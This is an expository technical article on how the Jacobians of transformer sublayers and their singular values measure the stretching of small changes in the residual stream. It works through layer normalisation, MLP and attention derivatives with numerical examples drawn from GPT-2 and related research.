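# Layer Jacobians and Their Singular Values as a Measure of Information Flow in Transformers

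## The residual stream, Jacobians and singular values

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. A series of layers changes these vectors, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which gives the effect of any small change in the layer's input on its output. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks such changes along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers compute them to find where in a network small differences grow and where they shrink. Some also treat them as a measure of how much information a layer passes on, which is much harder to justify.

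### A GPT-2 layer

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough that experiments on it run on a laptop. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it in four sizes (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The smallest, usually called GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and vectors of size d = 768. The next, GPT-2 medium, has 24 layers and d = 1,024.

Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer combines material from the token's own vector and from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. If x is a token's vector on entering the layer, then

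x′ = x + Attn(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

where x″ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The first line is a shorthand, since attention at one token also depends on the vectors of all the tokens before it. The code for a GPT-2 layer that thomwolf (2019) posted as *GPT-2 TensorFlow block class* consists of little more than these two additions. Inside the MLP, the vector expands to four times its size (3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small) and then shrinks back to d. LN stands for layer normalisation, which centres a vector and rescales it to a standard size before the sublayer uses it; its derivative matters for everything that follows and comes with the MLP sublayer.

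GPT-2 normalises only the copy of x that enters a sublayer. The x on the left of each plus sign, called the skip connection, passes through unchanged, so a sublayer can only add to a token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the "residual stream". It is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The final total contains 24 sublayer updates in GPT-2 small and 48 in GPT-2 medium. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

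### The Jacobian

Suppose f is a function that takes a vector of d numbers and returns another vector. Its Jacobian J at a point x is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. For a small displacement δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

and the error shrinks faster than δ does as δ goes to zero. Only one matrix has that property, so the Jacobian is the best linear description of f near x. The point x is the operating point. For a language model, a prompt determines it: one runs the prompt, records the activations, and takes the derivatives at those values.

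The function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁²) shows how the Jacobian's linear approximation becomes less accurate away from the point where it is computed. The Jacobian has rows (x₂, x₁) and (2x₁, 0), which at the point (1, 2) are (2, 1) and (2, 0). If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, the approximation gives (2.02, 1.02), and the true output is (2.02, 1.0201). If x₁ rises to 2, the approximation gives (4, 3), and the true output is (4, 4). At (0, 0), every entry of the Jacobian is zero, even though the function is not constant.

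A transformer sublayer takes all the token vectors as input. With n tokens of dimension d, its full Jacobian is an nd × nd matrix. This is easier to handle as a grid of token-pair Jacobians, each a d × d matrix describing how the output at one token responds to the input at the same or another token. In an MLP sublayer, only the Jacobians that pair a token with itself are nonzero. In an attention sublayer, the output at each token also responds to every earlier token. A single token-pair Jacobian in GPT-2 small has 589,824 entries, so people summarise it by its singular values.

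The Jacobian depends on the point at which it is evaluated, so an average over many prompts generally differs from the Jacobian at any one of them. This matters for the Jacobian lens, a tool for interpreting the inner states of language models that researchers at Anthropic recently introduced, because it averages Jacobians over prompts, tokens and output positions. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note that singular values are nonlinear functions of a matrix, so those of the average can be far from those of the individual matrices. They illustrate the difference with the top 100 singular values in four open models. As an extreme example, the identity matrix I and −I have singular values that all equal 1, but their average is the zero matrix, whose singular values are all 0.

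### Singular values

Every real matrix J has a singular value decomposition,

J = U Σ Vᵀ,

in which U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. These entries are the singular values. If vᵢ is the i-th column of V and uᵢ the i-th column of U, the decomposition amounts to the statement that Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ: an input along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, longer or shorter by the factor σᵢ. One can also get the σᵢ as the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ.

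All possible changes of length 1 to the residual stream at one token form a sphere in d dimensions. Multiplication by J turns this sphere into an ellipsoid whose semi-axes point along the uᵢ and have lengths σᵢ. If σᵢ is zero, the ellipsoid is flat along uᵢ, and the corresponding change in the input has no effect to first order.

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the spectral norm of J, the greatest length that J can give to a change of length 1. In several hundred dimensions, this worst case may be very far from the typical one. For a change in a random direction, the expected squared stretch is the mean of the σᵢ². For example, a 768 × 768 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 767 of zero has a spectral norm of 10, but its mean squared singular value is only 100/768, about 0.13, so a random change typically shrinks to roughly a third of its length. Several formulas, all called effective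 rank, measure how many directions carry appreciable weight.

### Spectral norm and spectral radius

Singular values are easy to confuse with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is the eigenvalue. The largest absolute eigenvalue is the spectral radius, which is never greater than the spectral norm and can be much smaller. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, because both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, but it maps the vector (0, 1) to (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long. The product AᵀA has rows (0.25, 2) and (2, 16.25), and its eigenvalues are about 16.496 and 0.0038. The singular values of A are the square roots of these, about 4.06 and 0.06.

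The spectral radius governs the long-run growth or decay of a vector under repeated multiplication by the same matrix. Starting from (0, 1), repeated multiplication by A gives vectors of length 4.03, 4.01, 3.00, 2.00, 1.25 and 0.75, and the lengths then continue to fall toward zero. The eigenvalues correctly imply this eventual decay, but for the first five steps the vector is longer than it was at the start. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights, so the long-run behavior of one repeated matrix does not describe it. The spectral norm is the relevant bound on the effect of one layer on one small change.

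What makes such behaviour possible is non-normality. A real matrix is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA, which is equivalent to its having a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors (with complex entries, if need be). For a normal matrix the singular values are simply the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and spectral norm and spectral radius coincide. The matrix A above fails the condition badly: all its eigenvectors lie along a single line. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measure the failure by the Henrici departure,

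√(‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖J‖,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. It is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 as the eigenvalues account for less and less of the matrix. For A it is √(16/16.5), or about 0.98.

Eigenvalues are also useful here. A layer's input and output are both in the residual stream, so we can ask whether the layer preserves a direction, reverses it or rotates it. Singular values don't include this information, because they are never negative and all the rotation is in U and V, and this is a serious loss once the skip connection is included.

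### The update Jacobian and the full Jacobian

A sublayer computes x′ = x + f(x), where f includes both the normalisation and the attention or MLP computation. The update Jacobian J is the derivative of f, and the full Jacobian, I + J, is the derivative of x′. If J = −I, a small change in the stream produces an equal and opposite change in the update, so the two cancel and the sublayer erases the stream, at least locally. If J = I, the update repeats the change and the sublayer doubles it. The singular values of J are all 1 in both cases, so they can't distinguish erasing from doubling.

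| Update Jacobian J | Singular values of J | Singular values of I + J | Fate of a small change in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| −I | all 1 | all 0 | disappears |
| 0 | all 0 | all 1 | passes unchanged |
| +I | all 1 | all 2 | doubles |
| rotation by 90° in pairs of coordinates | all 1 | all √2 ≈ 1.41 | grows by 1.41 and turns by 45° |

Cancellation of this kind may well occur in trained models, though over a few directions and not the whole stream. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do a sort of memory management, clearing out what others have written. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads that attend mainly to the current token have large negative eigenvalues in the matrix that maps their input to their output. Elhage and colleagues offer deletion as a possible reading of these weights and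 add that it may happen only in some contexts. If a sublayer does delete a single unit direction v, its update Jacobian J is −vvᵀ. J then responds most to v, with a singular value of 1 for v and 0 for all directions orthogonal to it, while I + J has a singular value of 0 for v and 1 for the rest.

Every singular value of the full Jacobian I + J differs from 1 by at most σ₁(J), the spectral norm of the update Jacobian J. If σ₁(J) is 0.1, the full Jacobian cannot stretch or shrink any vector by more than a tenth. If it is 5, the bound allows singular values anywhere from 0 to 6 and is of little help. So a full Jacobian with singular values close to 1 may only mean that the update is small relative to the skip connection. Fernando and Guitchounts give a related warning that the skip connection can mask a very uneven update, so they analyse both matrices. They write J for the full Jacobian and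 R = J − I for the update, whereas J denotes the update Jacobian here.

Two details are worth keeping in mind. The identity matrix enters only where a token responds to itself. For two different tokens no skip connection joins them, and the update and full Jacobians of an attention sublayer are the same matrix. And a whole layer has both sublayers in sequence, so that by the chain rule its full Jacobian at one token is

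(I + J_MLP)(I + J_Attn) = I + J_Attn + J_MLP + J_MLP J_Attn,

with the MLP's derivative taken at x′, after attention has made its addition. The update Jacobian of the layer is everything after the first I, and the last term makes it more than the sum of its parts.

### Where the approach comes from

The formula x + f(x) has the form of a step in Euler's method, the simplest procedure for simulating a system whose state changes at the rate f(x). Euler's method adds f(x) times a small time step to the current state. A residual layer does the same with a time step of 1, so one can treat depth as time and the residual stream as the changing state. Farid (2026), in a review titled *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces this observation to 2017 work on residual networks by E, by Haber and Ruthotto, and by Lu and colleagues, which led to models with continuous depth. The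 analogy lets one apply the tools of stability analysis, in which the Jacobian has always been central. Farid notes that the analogy is imperfect because each layer has its own weights and the number of steps is fixed and small, from 6 to about 100. Quantities defined over infinite time, such as the Lyapunov exponent (the average rate at which a small disturbance grows), exist for a transformer only in finite-time versions.

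A second line of work studied untrained networks with random weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed plain feed-forward networks in the limit of very wide layers. They showed that each layer multiplies the average squared length of a small random change in its input by a factor χ₁, which depends on the spread of the weights and the mean squared slope of the activation function. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the network, and if it is above 1 they separate. Over 24 layers, a factor of 1.1 increases the squared length nearly tenfold, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to about 8 per cent of its original value.

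Singular values can vary widely even when their mean square is exactly 1, as Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) showed in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*. They computed the distribution of singular values for the Jacobian from a network's input to its output. In a linear network with random Gaussian weights, scaled so that the mean squared singular value is 1, the largest squared singular value grows in proportion to depth. By their formula it is about 34 at 12 layers, so the most amplified direction is stretched by a factor of 5.8. With random orthogonal weights every singular value is exactly 1, which is called dynamical isometry. Networks with ReLU activations (which set negative inputs to zero) cannot reach it, but networks with sigmoid-shaped activations can come close if their initial weights are orthogonal. In experiments with 200-layer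 networks, those closer to isometry learned faster than poorly conditioned ones, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

Pennington and colleagues were interested in training. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so the factors that stretch a change on its way forward also stretch the error signal on its way back, and a network learns slowly when these factors are very uneven. Radford and colleagues took a related precaution in GPT-2 by scaling down the initial weights of the residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of such layers, to allow for the accumulation of updates along the stream. But Pennington and colleagues' theory dealt with networks that had random weights and no attention, layer normalisation or skip connections. Fernando and Guitchounts compared OLMo 3 7B with its own untrained starting point, where the full Jacobian of every layer after the first was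 close to symmetric. They found that training had made the early and middle layers markedly more non-normal.

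## The Jacobian of an MLP sublayer

An MLP sublayer is easier to differentiate than an attention sublayer, because its output at a token depends only on the residual stream at that token. In GPT-2 small the computation has four steps. The sublayer normalises the 768 entries of the stream, multiplies the result by a matrix W_in to get 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU to each of them, and multiplies by a matrix W_out to return to 768 numbers:

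f(x) = W_out GELU(z) + b_out, with z = W_in LN(x) + b_in

Each of the 3,072 entries of z belongs to one neuron. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the four steps, with the earliest step furthest to the right, and gives the update Jacobian

J = W_out diag(GELU′(z)) W_in J_LN

where diag(GELU′(z)) is a diagonal matrix with one slope per neuron and J_LN is the derivative of layer normalisation. The weights W_in and W_out are the same for every prompt, so the operating point enters only through J_LN and the slopes. Vo and Tong, in *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, define the MLP Jacobian of GPT-2 this way, with the normalisation included, and find the largest norms in the first and last layers. Other work starts the MLP after the normalisation, which removes J_LN from the product and can change the singular values a great deal.

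### Layer normalisation

GPT-2 normalises a vector x by the formula

LN(x) = gain ⊙ (x − μ)/s + bias

where μ is the mean of the entries, ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry, and gain and bias are learned vectors. The divisor s is √(variance + ε), in which ε is a tiny constant (0.00001 in GPT-2) that prevents division by zero. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* has a useful geometric description of this. That 2023 paper splits the operation into a projection and a rescaling: subtracting the mean projects x onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, …, 1), and dividing by s gives the result a length of √d.

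To get the derivative, write the centred vector as c = Px, with P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. A small change dx alters c by P dx. Since s² = cᵀc/d + ε, it alters s by cᵀdx/(ds). The quotient rule then gives

d(c/s) = (1/s) (P − ccᵀ/(ds²)) dx

Let u be the unit vector along c. The last term equals a·uuᵀ, where a = variance/(variance + ε). For a variance of 3, a differs from 1 by about three parts in a million. Setting it to 1 and restoring the gain gives

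J_LN = diag(gain) (1/s) (P − uuᵀ)

The bias is a constant and drops out.

*KiteNorm* (2026) proves that P − uuᵀ is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it is symmetric and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The proof uses the fact that u is perpendicular to 1, because the entries of c sum to zero. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes the same matrix as a product of two projections, (I − uuᵀ)P. In GPT-2 small, the matrix has 766 singular values equal to 1 and two equal to 0. Before the gain acts, normalisation multiplies changes in 766 perpendicular directions by 1/s and cancels changes in the other two. Adding the same number to every entry of x shifts only the mean, and lengthening the centred vector changes only s, so normalisation removes both changes. The gain then multiplies each output entry by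 its own factor, which spreads out the nonzero singular values but cannot bring back a cancelled direction.

For example, x = (3, −1, −1, −1) has mean 0, variance 3 and s of about 1.73, so with a gain of 1 the normalised vector is about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). A step of length 0.1 along (0, 1, −1, 0)/√2 is perpendicular to both 1 and x, and it changes the output by 0.1/1.73, or about 0.058. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) to x, or scaling x up, leaves the output unchanged. Raising only the first entry from 3 to 3.1 also leaves it unchanged, because (1, 0, 0, 0) is a combination of x and (1, 1, 1, 1).

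Doubling x to (6, −2, −2, −2) leaves the normalised vector unchanged but doubles s, so the same 0.1 step now changes the output by only 0.029. The whole sublayer behaves this way because its update f(x) depends on x only through LN(x). Apart from the tiny effect of ε, f(tx) = f(x) for every positive t, and differentiating both sides with respect to x gives J(tx) = J(x)/t. Doubling the stream therefore halves every singular value of the update Jacobian, although the update itself stays the same.

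The skip connection limits the effect of the two cancelled directions. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) compares two designs. GPT-2 uses the pre-LN design, in which each sublayer normalises only its own input. There J1 = 0, so (I + J)1 = 1. A change along the all-ones direction therefore passes through the sublayer unchanged, and the spectral norm of the full Jacobian is at least 1. The original transformer used the post-LN design, which normalises the sum x + f(x). Its full Jacobian is J_LN(I + J), where J_LN is evaluated at that sum, so the residual stream itself loses the two directions. Xiong and colleagues proved that at the start of training, gradients near the output are large in a post-LN transformer and well behaved in a pre-LN one.

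### Growing residual norms

The factor 1/s matters because the residual stream tends to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for this growth. If each of L layers adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L. A later layer must then produce an output of length about √L to have about as much influence as everything before it. Layers that do this make the stream grow even faster.

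The rule that J shrinks in proportion to 1/s applies to one sublayer at different operating points. It does not determine how J changes from layer to layer, because later sublayers have different weights. The same paper suggests that the gain produces the larger late outputs, since regularisation keeps the weight matrices small. If the gain grew as fast as s, it would fully cancel the 1/s factor in the Jacobian.

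In at least one set of models, it seems not to have done so. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained pre-LN models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and otherwise identical architecture. In the deeper models, the variance of the final stream was higher and the Frobenius norm of the layers' update Jacobians (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) was lower, so the full Jacobians were closer to the identity. They measured whole layers, including attention, so the results do not isolate the MLP.

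The scale s also varies between tokens of one prompt. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that in GPT-2 medium the first token's vector has a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. With d = 1,024 and entries whose mean is near zero, s is then about 112 and 1/s about 0.009. MLP Jacobians should therefore be much smaller at the first token than elsewhere, so an average over all positions mixes small Jacobians with much larger ones.

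Baroni and colleagues also replaced s by a fixed number, one normalisation at a time, while briefly fine-tuning the model. For GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four sizes, the loss on held-out text was 0.025 higher than in a fine-tuned control that kept its normalisation. The derivative of the replacement is diag(gain)P divided by a constant. It has no uuᵀ term, so lengthening the stream changes the update, and the scale no longer depends on the token. Two models can thus predict text almost equally well even though their Jacobians differ in this respect, which is a reason for caution in assuming that the cancelled direction u has a function.

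### The gates

GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it: GELU(z) = zΦ(z). Its slope is

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

where φ is the normal density. The slope is near 0 for very negative z, reaches its minimum of about −0.13 at z = −1.41, and crosses zero at about −0.75. It is 0.5 at z = 0, peaks at about 1.13 at z = 1.41 and then settles towards 1. Each slope acts as a gate on one neuron. The older ReLU function has gates that are exactly 0 or 1, whereas GELU also allows partly open gates and slightly negative ones, which reverse the sign of a neuron's contribution.

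The MLP Jacobian is a sum over neurons:

J = Σₖ GELU′(zₖ) · outₖ · inₖᵀ J_LN

Here inₖ is the k-th row of W_in, written as a column, and outₖ is the k-th column of W_out. Each term is a rank-one matrix that maps one input direction, inₖ, to one output direction, outₖ. The prompt determines the values zₖ and therefore which terms contribute, so two prompts that activate different neurons can have very different Jacobians in the same sublayer.

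An MLP with a single neuron shows both effects of the operating point. Suppose d = 4, the input weight vector is in = (0, 1, −1, 0), the output weight vector has length 1, and there are no biases or gains. The Jacobian has one nonzero singular value, which is the absolute value of the gate times the length of inᵀJ_LN.

| Operating point x | z | Gate | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
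| (−1, 3, −1, −1) | 2.31 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| (−1, −1, 3, −1) | −2.31 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The gate more than doubles from the top row to the middle row, but the singular value rises by only about a fifth. This is because part of the neuron's input direction at (−1, 3, −1, −1) lies along u, and the normalisation removes that part.

Many newer models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU and a simpler normalisation, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, derive the Jacobians of both. RMSNorm cancels only one direction, the one along x. The SwiGLU sublayer multiplies W_up x, entry by entry, by a smooth function (SiLU) of W_gate x, and a third matrix, W_down, maps the product back to the stream. By the product rule, the Jacobian after the normalisation is

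W_down [diag(SiLU(W_gate x)) W_up + diag((W_up x) ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate x)) W_gate]

The diagonal entries here depend on the size of W_gate x and W_up x, so no fixed number such as 1.13 limits them.

### A bound from the weights, and an estimate

The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms, and the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry. For a GPT-2 MLP sublayer this gives

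σ₁(J) ≤ 1.13 · σ₁(W_out) · σ₁(W_in) · g_max / s

where g_max is the largest absolute entry of the gain. Only s depends on the prompt. Since s is never less than √ε, about 0.003, one can even remove the prompt altogether by replacing 1/s with 316, but the result is far too large to be informative.

The bound with the actual s is also loose, sometimes extremely. Suppose that W_in and W_out are both the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, and that the first neuron's gate is closed (0) and the second's is fully open (1). Leaving out the normalisation, the true Jacobian is diagonal with entries 0 and 1, so its spectral norm is 1. The bound is 1.13 × 10 × 10 = 113. It assumes that every gate is at its maximum, although a gate reaches 1.13 only for z near 1.41 and many gates may be nearly closed. It also assumes that the output direction each matrix amplifies most is the input direction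 the next matrix amplifies most. There is no obvious reason for trained weights to line up this way, and the normalisation may already have weakened the direction that W_in amplifies most.

The average stretch is easier to predict than the greatest one. Jaca and colleagues estimate the mean squared singular value of the MLP, after normalisation, as

‖W_in‖² ‖W_out‖² γ / (dm)

where m is the number of neurons, γ is the mean squared gate, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Two simplifications lead to this formula. It ignores the cross-terms between different neurons, which should largely cancel, and it treats all neurons as having weights of about the same length. If every neuron in GPT-2 small had input and output weights of length 1, the estimate would be 3,072γ/768 = 4γ. A mean squared gate of 0.1 would then give 0.4, and a random change would typically shrink to about 63 per cent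 of its length.

Jaca and colleagues tested the SwiGLU version of the estimate on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. The estimate followed the exact values closely except in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens inflated the mean. Computing it requires activations from real prompts as well as the weights. The measured mean was above 1 in all but the first few layers, and the spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, so they conclude that the MLP generally expands perturbations. This conclusion applies to the MLP without its normalisation. The sublayer's update Jacobian also includes the normalisation's derivative, which can turn this expansion into contraction when the stream's s is well above 1.

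### Jacobians between sparse features

Individual coordinates of the residual stream usually have no clear meaning, so the entries of J are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features or latents, often correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output. They penalised the absolute values of the entries of the Jacobian between the two sets of features, to encourage each output feature to depend on only a few input features.

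The full matrix is too large to compute directly. With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it would have around a trillion entries. But the autoencoders keep only the k largest features for each token, with k = 32 in most experiments, and every entry for an inactive feature is zero. What remains is a 32 × 32 matrix,

W_enc W_out diag(GELU′(z)) W_in W_dec

in which W_dec contains the dictionary directions of the active input features and W_enc the encoder weights of the active output features. Computing it takes three matrix multiplications and a few cheaper operations, so training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

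Farnik and colleagues used small Pythia models and 300 million tokens of training text. With a suitable penalty, far fewer entries of the Jacobian were above 0.01 than with ordinary autoencoders, and the reconstructions were only slightly worse. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, and the penalty made a larger difference in the trained models. This suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned and not merely the method. However, the number of entries above a fixed threshold also falls if all the entries shrink together, so it is not a pure measure of sparsity.

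Singular values cannot detect this kind of structure. The 2 × 2 identity matrix and a rotation by 45° both have singular values of 1 and 1, but the identity has two nonzero entries, connecting each input to one output, and the rotation has four, connecting each input to both outputs. Sparsity depends on the choice of features, whereas singular values stay the same under any rotation of the input or output.

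Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the Jacobian predicts the effect of a large change. They lowered one input feature by 1, when the median activation was 2.5. In Pythia-410m, the Jacobian entry predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of feature pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88 per cent of the relationships were linear, 10 per cent were zero up to a threshold and linear above it, and 2 per cent were neither. Most of the inaccurate predictions came from features close to such a threshold, where the change switched the output feature off.

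These results come from changing one feature at a time, so they don't show what happens when many features change together. They also cover only GPT-2-style MLPs, one layer at a time. The MLP in these experiments begins after the normalisation, so we can't infer from its near-linearity how a large change in the residual stream affects s.

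## The Jacobian of an attention sublayer

Unlike an MLP sublayer, an attention sublayer computes a weighted sum of vectors from a token and the tokens before it, and the same vectors also determine the weights. A small change in one of these vectors can therefore alter both the vectors a head sums and their weights.

### One attention head

GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. Take one head, and let y_j = LN(x_j) be the normalised vector of token j. The head computes a score for each pair of tokens,

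s_ij = y_iᵀ W_QK y_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K / √k

Here W_Q maps y_i to a "query" of k numbers, W_K maps y_j to a "key" of the same size, and the score is their dot product divided by √k. In GPT-2 small, k is 64. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₗ exp(s_il)

where l runs only over tokens 1 to i, because a mask in GPT-2 gives later tokens a weight of zero. The output of the head at token i is

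o_i = Σⱼ a_ij W_OV y_j

The value-output matrix W_OV is the product of a matrix that reduces y_j to 64 numbers and a matrix that maps these back to 768, so its rank is at most 64.

Now change each y_j by a small amount dy_j. By the product rule,

do_i = Σⱼ a_ij W_OV dy_j + Σⱼ da_ij W_OV y_j

The derivative of the softmax is da_ij = a_ij (ds_ij − Σₗ a_il ds_il), so a weight grows only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. If m_i = Σⱼ a_ij y_j is the attention-weighted mean of the vectors, this gives

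Σⱼ da_ij y_j = Σⱼ a_ij ds_ij (y_j − m_i)

A score changes if either the key or the query changes: ds_ij = y_iᵀ W_QK dy_j + y_jᵀ W_QKᵀ dy_i. Substituting this and collecting everything that multiplies the change at token j gives the token-pair Jacobian of the head:

J_ij = a_ij W_OV + a_ij W_OV (y_j − m_i)(W_QKᵀ y_i)ᵀ + [i = j] W_OV C_i W_QKᵀ

where [i = j] is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and C_i = Σⱼ a_ij (y_j − m_i)(y_j − m_i)ᵀ is the attention-weighted covariance of the vectors. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, write the Jacobian in this form. They call its parts value transport, key gating and query gating; the names used here are the copying term, the key term and the query term.

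The copying term a_ij W_OV is the response with the attention weights held fixed. The key term arises because a change at token j changes how much attention token j receives. It is a rank-one matrix that responds to a single input direction, W_QKᵀ y_i, and moves the output along a single direction, the image under W_OV of the difference between y_j and the mean. The query term appears only in a token's response to its own input. A change in y_i alters the query and so redistributes the weights over all the tokens, and the effect depends on how much the vectors differ.

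GPT-2 also adds learned bias vectors to its queries, keys and values. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) shows that these matter little here. The key bias adds the same number to all of a token's scores, which leaves its attention weights unchanged. The value bias adds a constant to the output. Only the query bias enters the Jacobian explicitly, as a fixed vector added to the query in the key term.

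### An example with two tokens

Suppose a head at the second token of a prompt gives weight 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the token itself, and W_OV is the identity. The copying term is then 0.9 I for the previous token and 0.1 I for the token itself.

The other terms depend on the vectors, and for two tokens they all contain the factor 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. As an example, let d = 2, y₁ = (1, 0) and y₂ = (0, 1), and let the only nonzero entry of W_QK be ln 9 ≈ 2.197, in row 2 and column 1. The scores at the second token are then 2.197 for the previous token and 0 for itself, which gives the weights 0.9 and 0.1.

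| Term | Response to the previous token | Response to the token itself |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) |
| Key | (0.20, 0), (−0.20, 0) | (−0.20, 0), (0.20, 0) |
| Query | none | (0, 0.20), (0, −0.20) |
| Sum | (1.10, 0), (−0.20, 0.90) | (−0.10, 0.20), (0.20, −0.10) |
| Singular values of the sum | 1.14 and 0.86 | 0.30 and 0.10 |

Each pair of brackets holds one row of a matrix. The two key terms are equal and opposite because the weights depend only on the difference between the two scores.

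With the weights fixed, the head shrinks every change in the previous token to 0.9 of its length. When the weights can respond, it stretches some changes to as much as 1.14 times their length. Do and Thai call such a reversal a gating-induced regime switch. For a direction that copying alone would shrink, they divide the squared length that the key and query terms add by the squared length that copying removes. If this ratio exceeds 1, a change in that direction grows. The largest ratio over all directions is an eigenvalue, about 2.6 in the example, so one calculation shows whether attention stretches any of them. The ratio can be high simply because copying removes very little, so a high ratio does not show that attention has overcome a strong contraction. Do and Thai tested the theory on four pretrained transformer architectures by applying small perturbations. Random search often missed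 the directions that copying shrinks strongly and full attention stretches, but the eigenvalue calculation found them directly.

### When the key and query terms vanish

If a head puts all its weight on one token, the mean m_i equals that token's vector. The covariance C_i is then zero, because the difference y_j − m_i is zero for this token and the weight is zero for every other token. Only the copying term remains, and it equals W_OV for the attended token. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly 1, but the key and query terms shrink toward zero as the weight approaches 1. For two tokens with weights a and 1 − a, they are proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 at a = 0.9 and about 0.01 at a = 0.99.

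The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so the Jacobian of each head there is exactly W_OV, whatever the token is. A measurement at the first token therefore doesn't reflect how attention chooses between tokens.

A head that spreads its attention widely also has no key or query term if all the attended vectors are identical, because moving weight from one to another doesn't change the output. More generally, the query term can move the output only along directions in which the attended vectors differ, as Do and Thai prove, so its rank is at most the number of attended tokens minus one. *Echo* (2026) gives the combined limit on the rank for one head, which is the smallest of the output dimension, the query dimension and the number of tokens minus one. In GPT-2 small, the query term of one head therefore has a rank of at most 64 at any token. At the tenth token its rank is at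 most 9, so at least 759 of its 768 singular values are zero.

### Several heads and layer normalisation

The update Jacobian of the sublayer is the sum of the Jacobians of its heads, multiplied on the right by the derivative of layer normalisation at the input token:

J_ij = (Σ_h J_ij of head h) · J_LN(x_j)

Although the heads' Jacobians add, their singular values do not. For example, two heads that attend to the same token with opposite value-output matrices can each have a large Jacobian, but their copying terms cancel. This cancellation may be modest in practice. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared the size of the summed copying terms with the size they would have if the heads' contributions were orthogonal. The two sizes stayed within 5 per cent of each other throughout the training of Pythia-410M,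 and in four fully trained models the sum was at most 17 per cent smaller than in the orthogonal case. The limited cancellation may help explain why attention weights, scaled by the length of what each head writes, correlate fairly well with each input token's influence on the model's final output (0.635 on average in Qwen2.5-0.5B).

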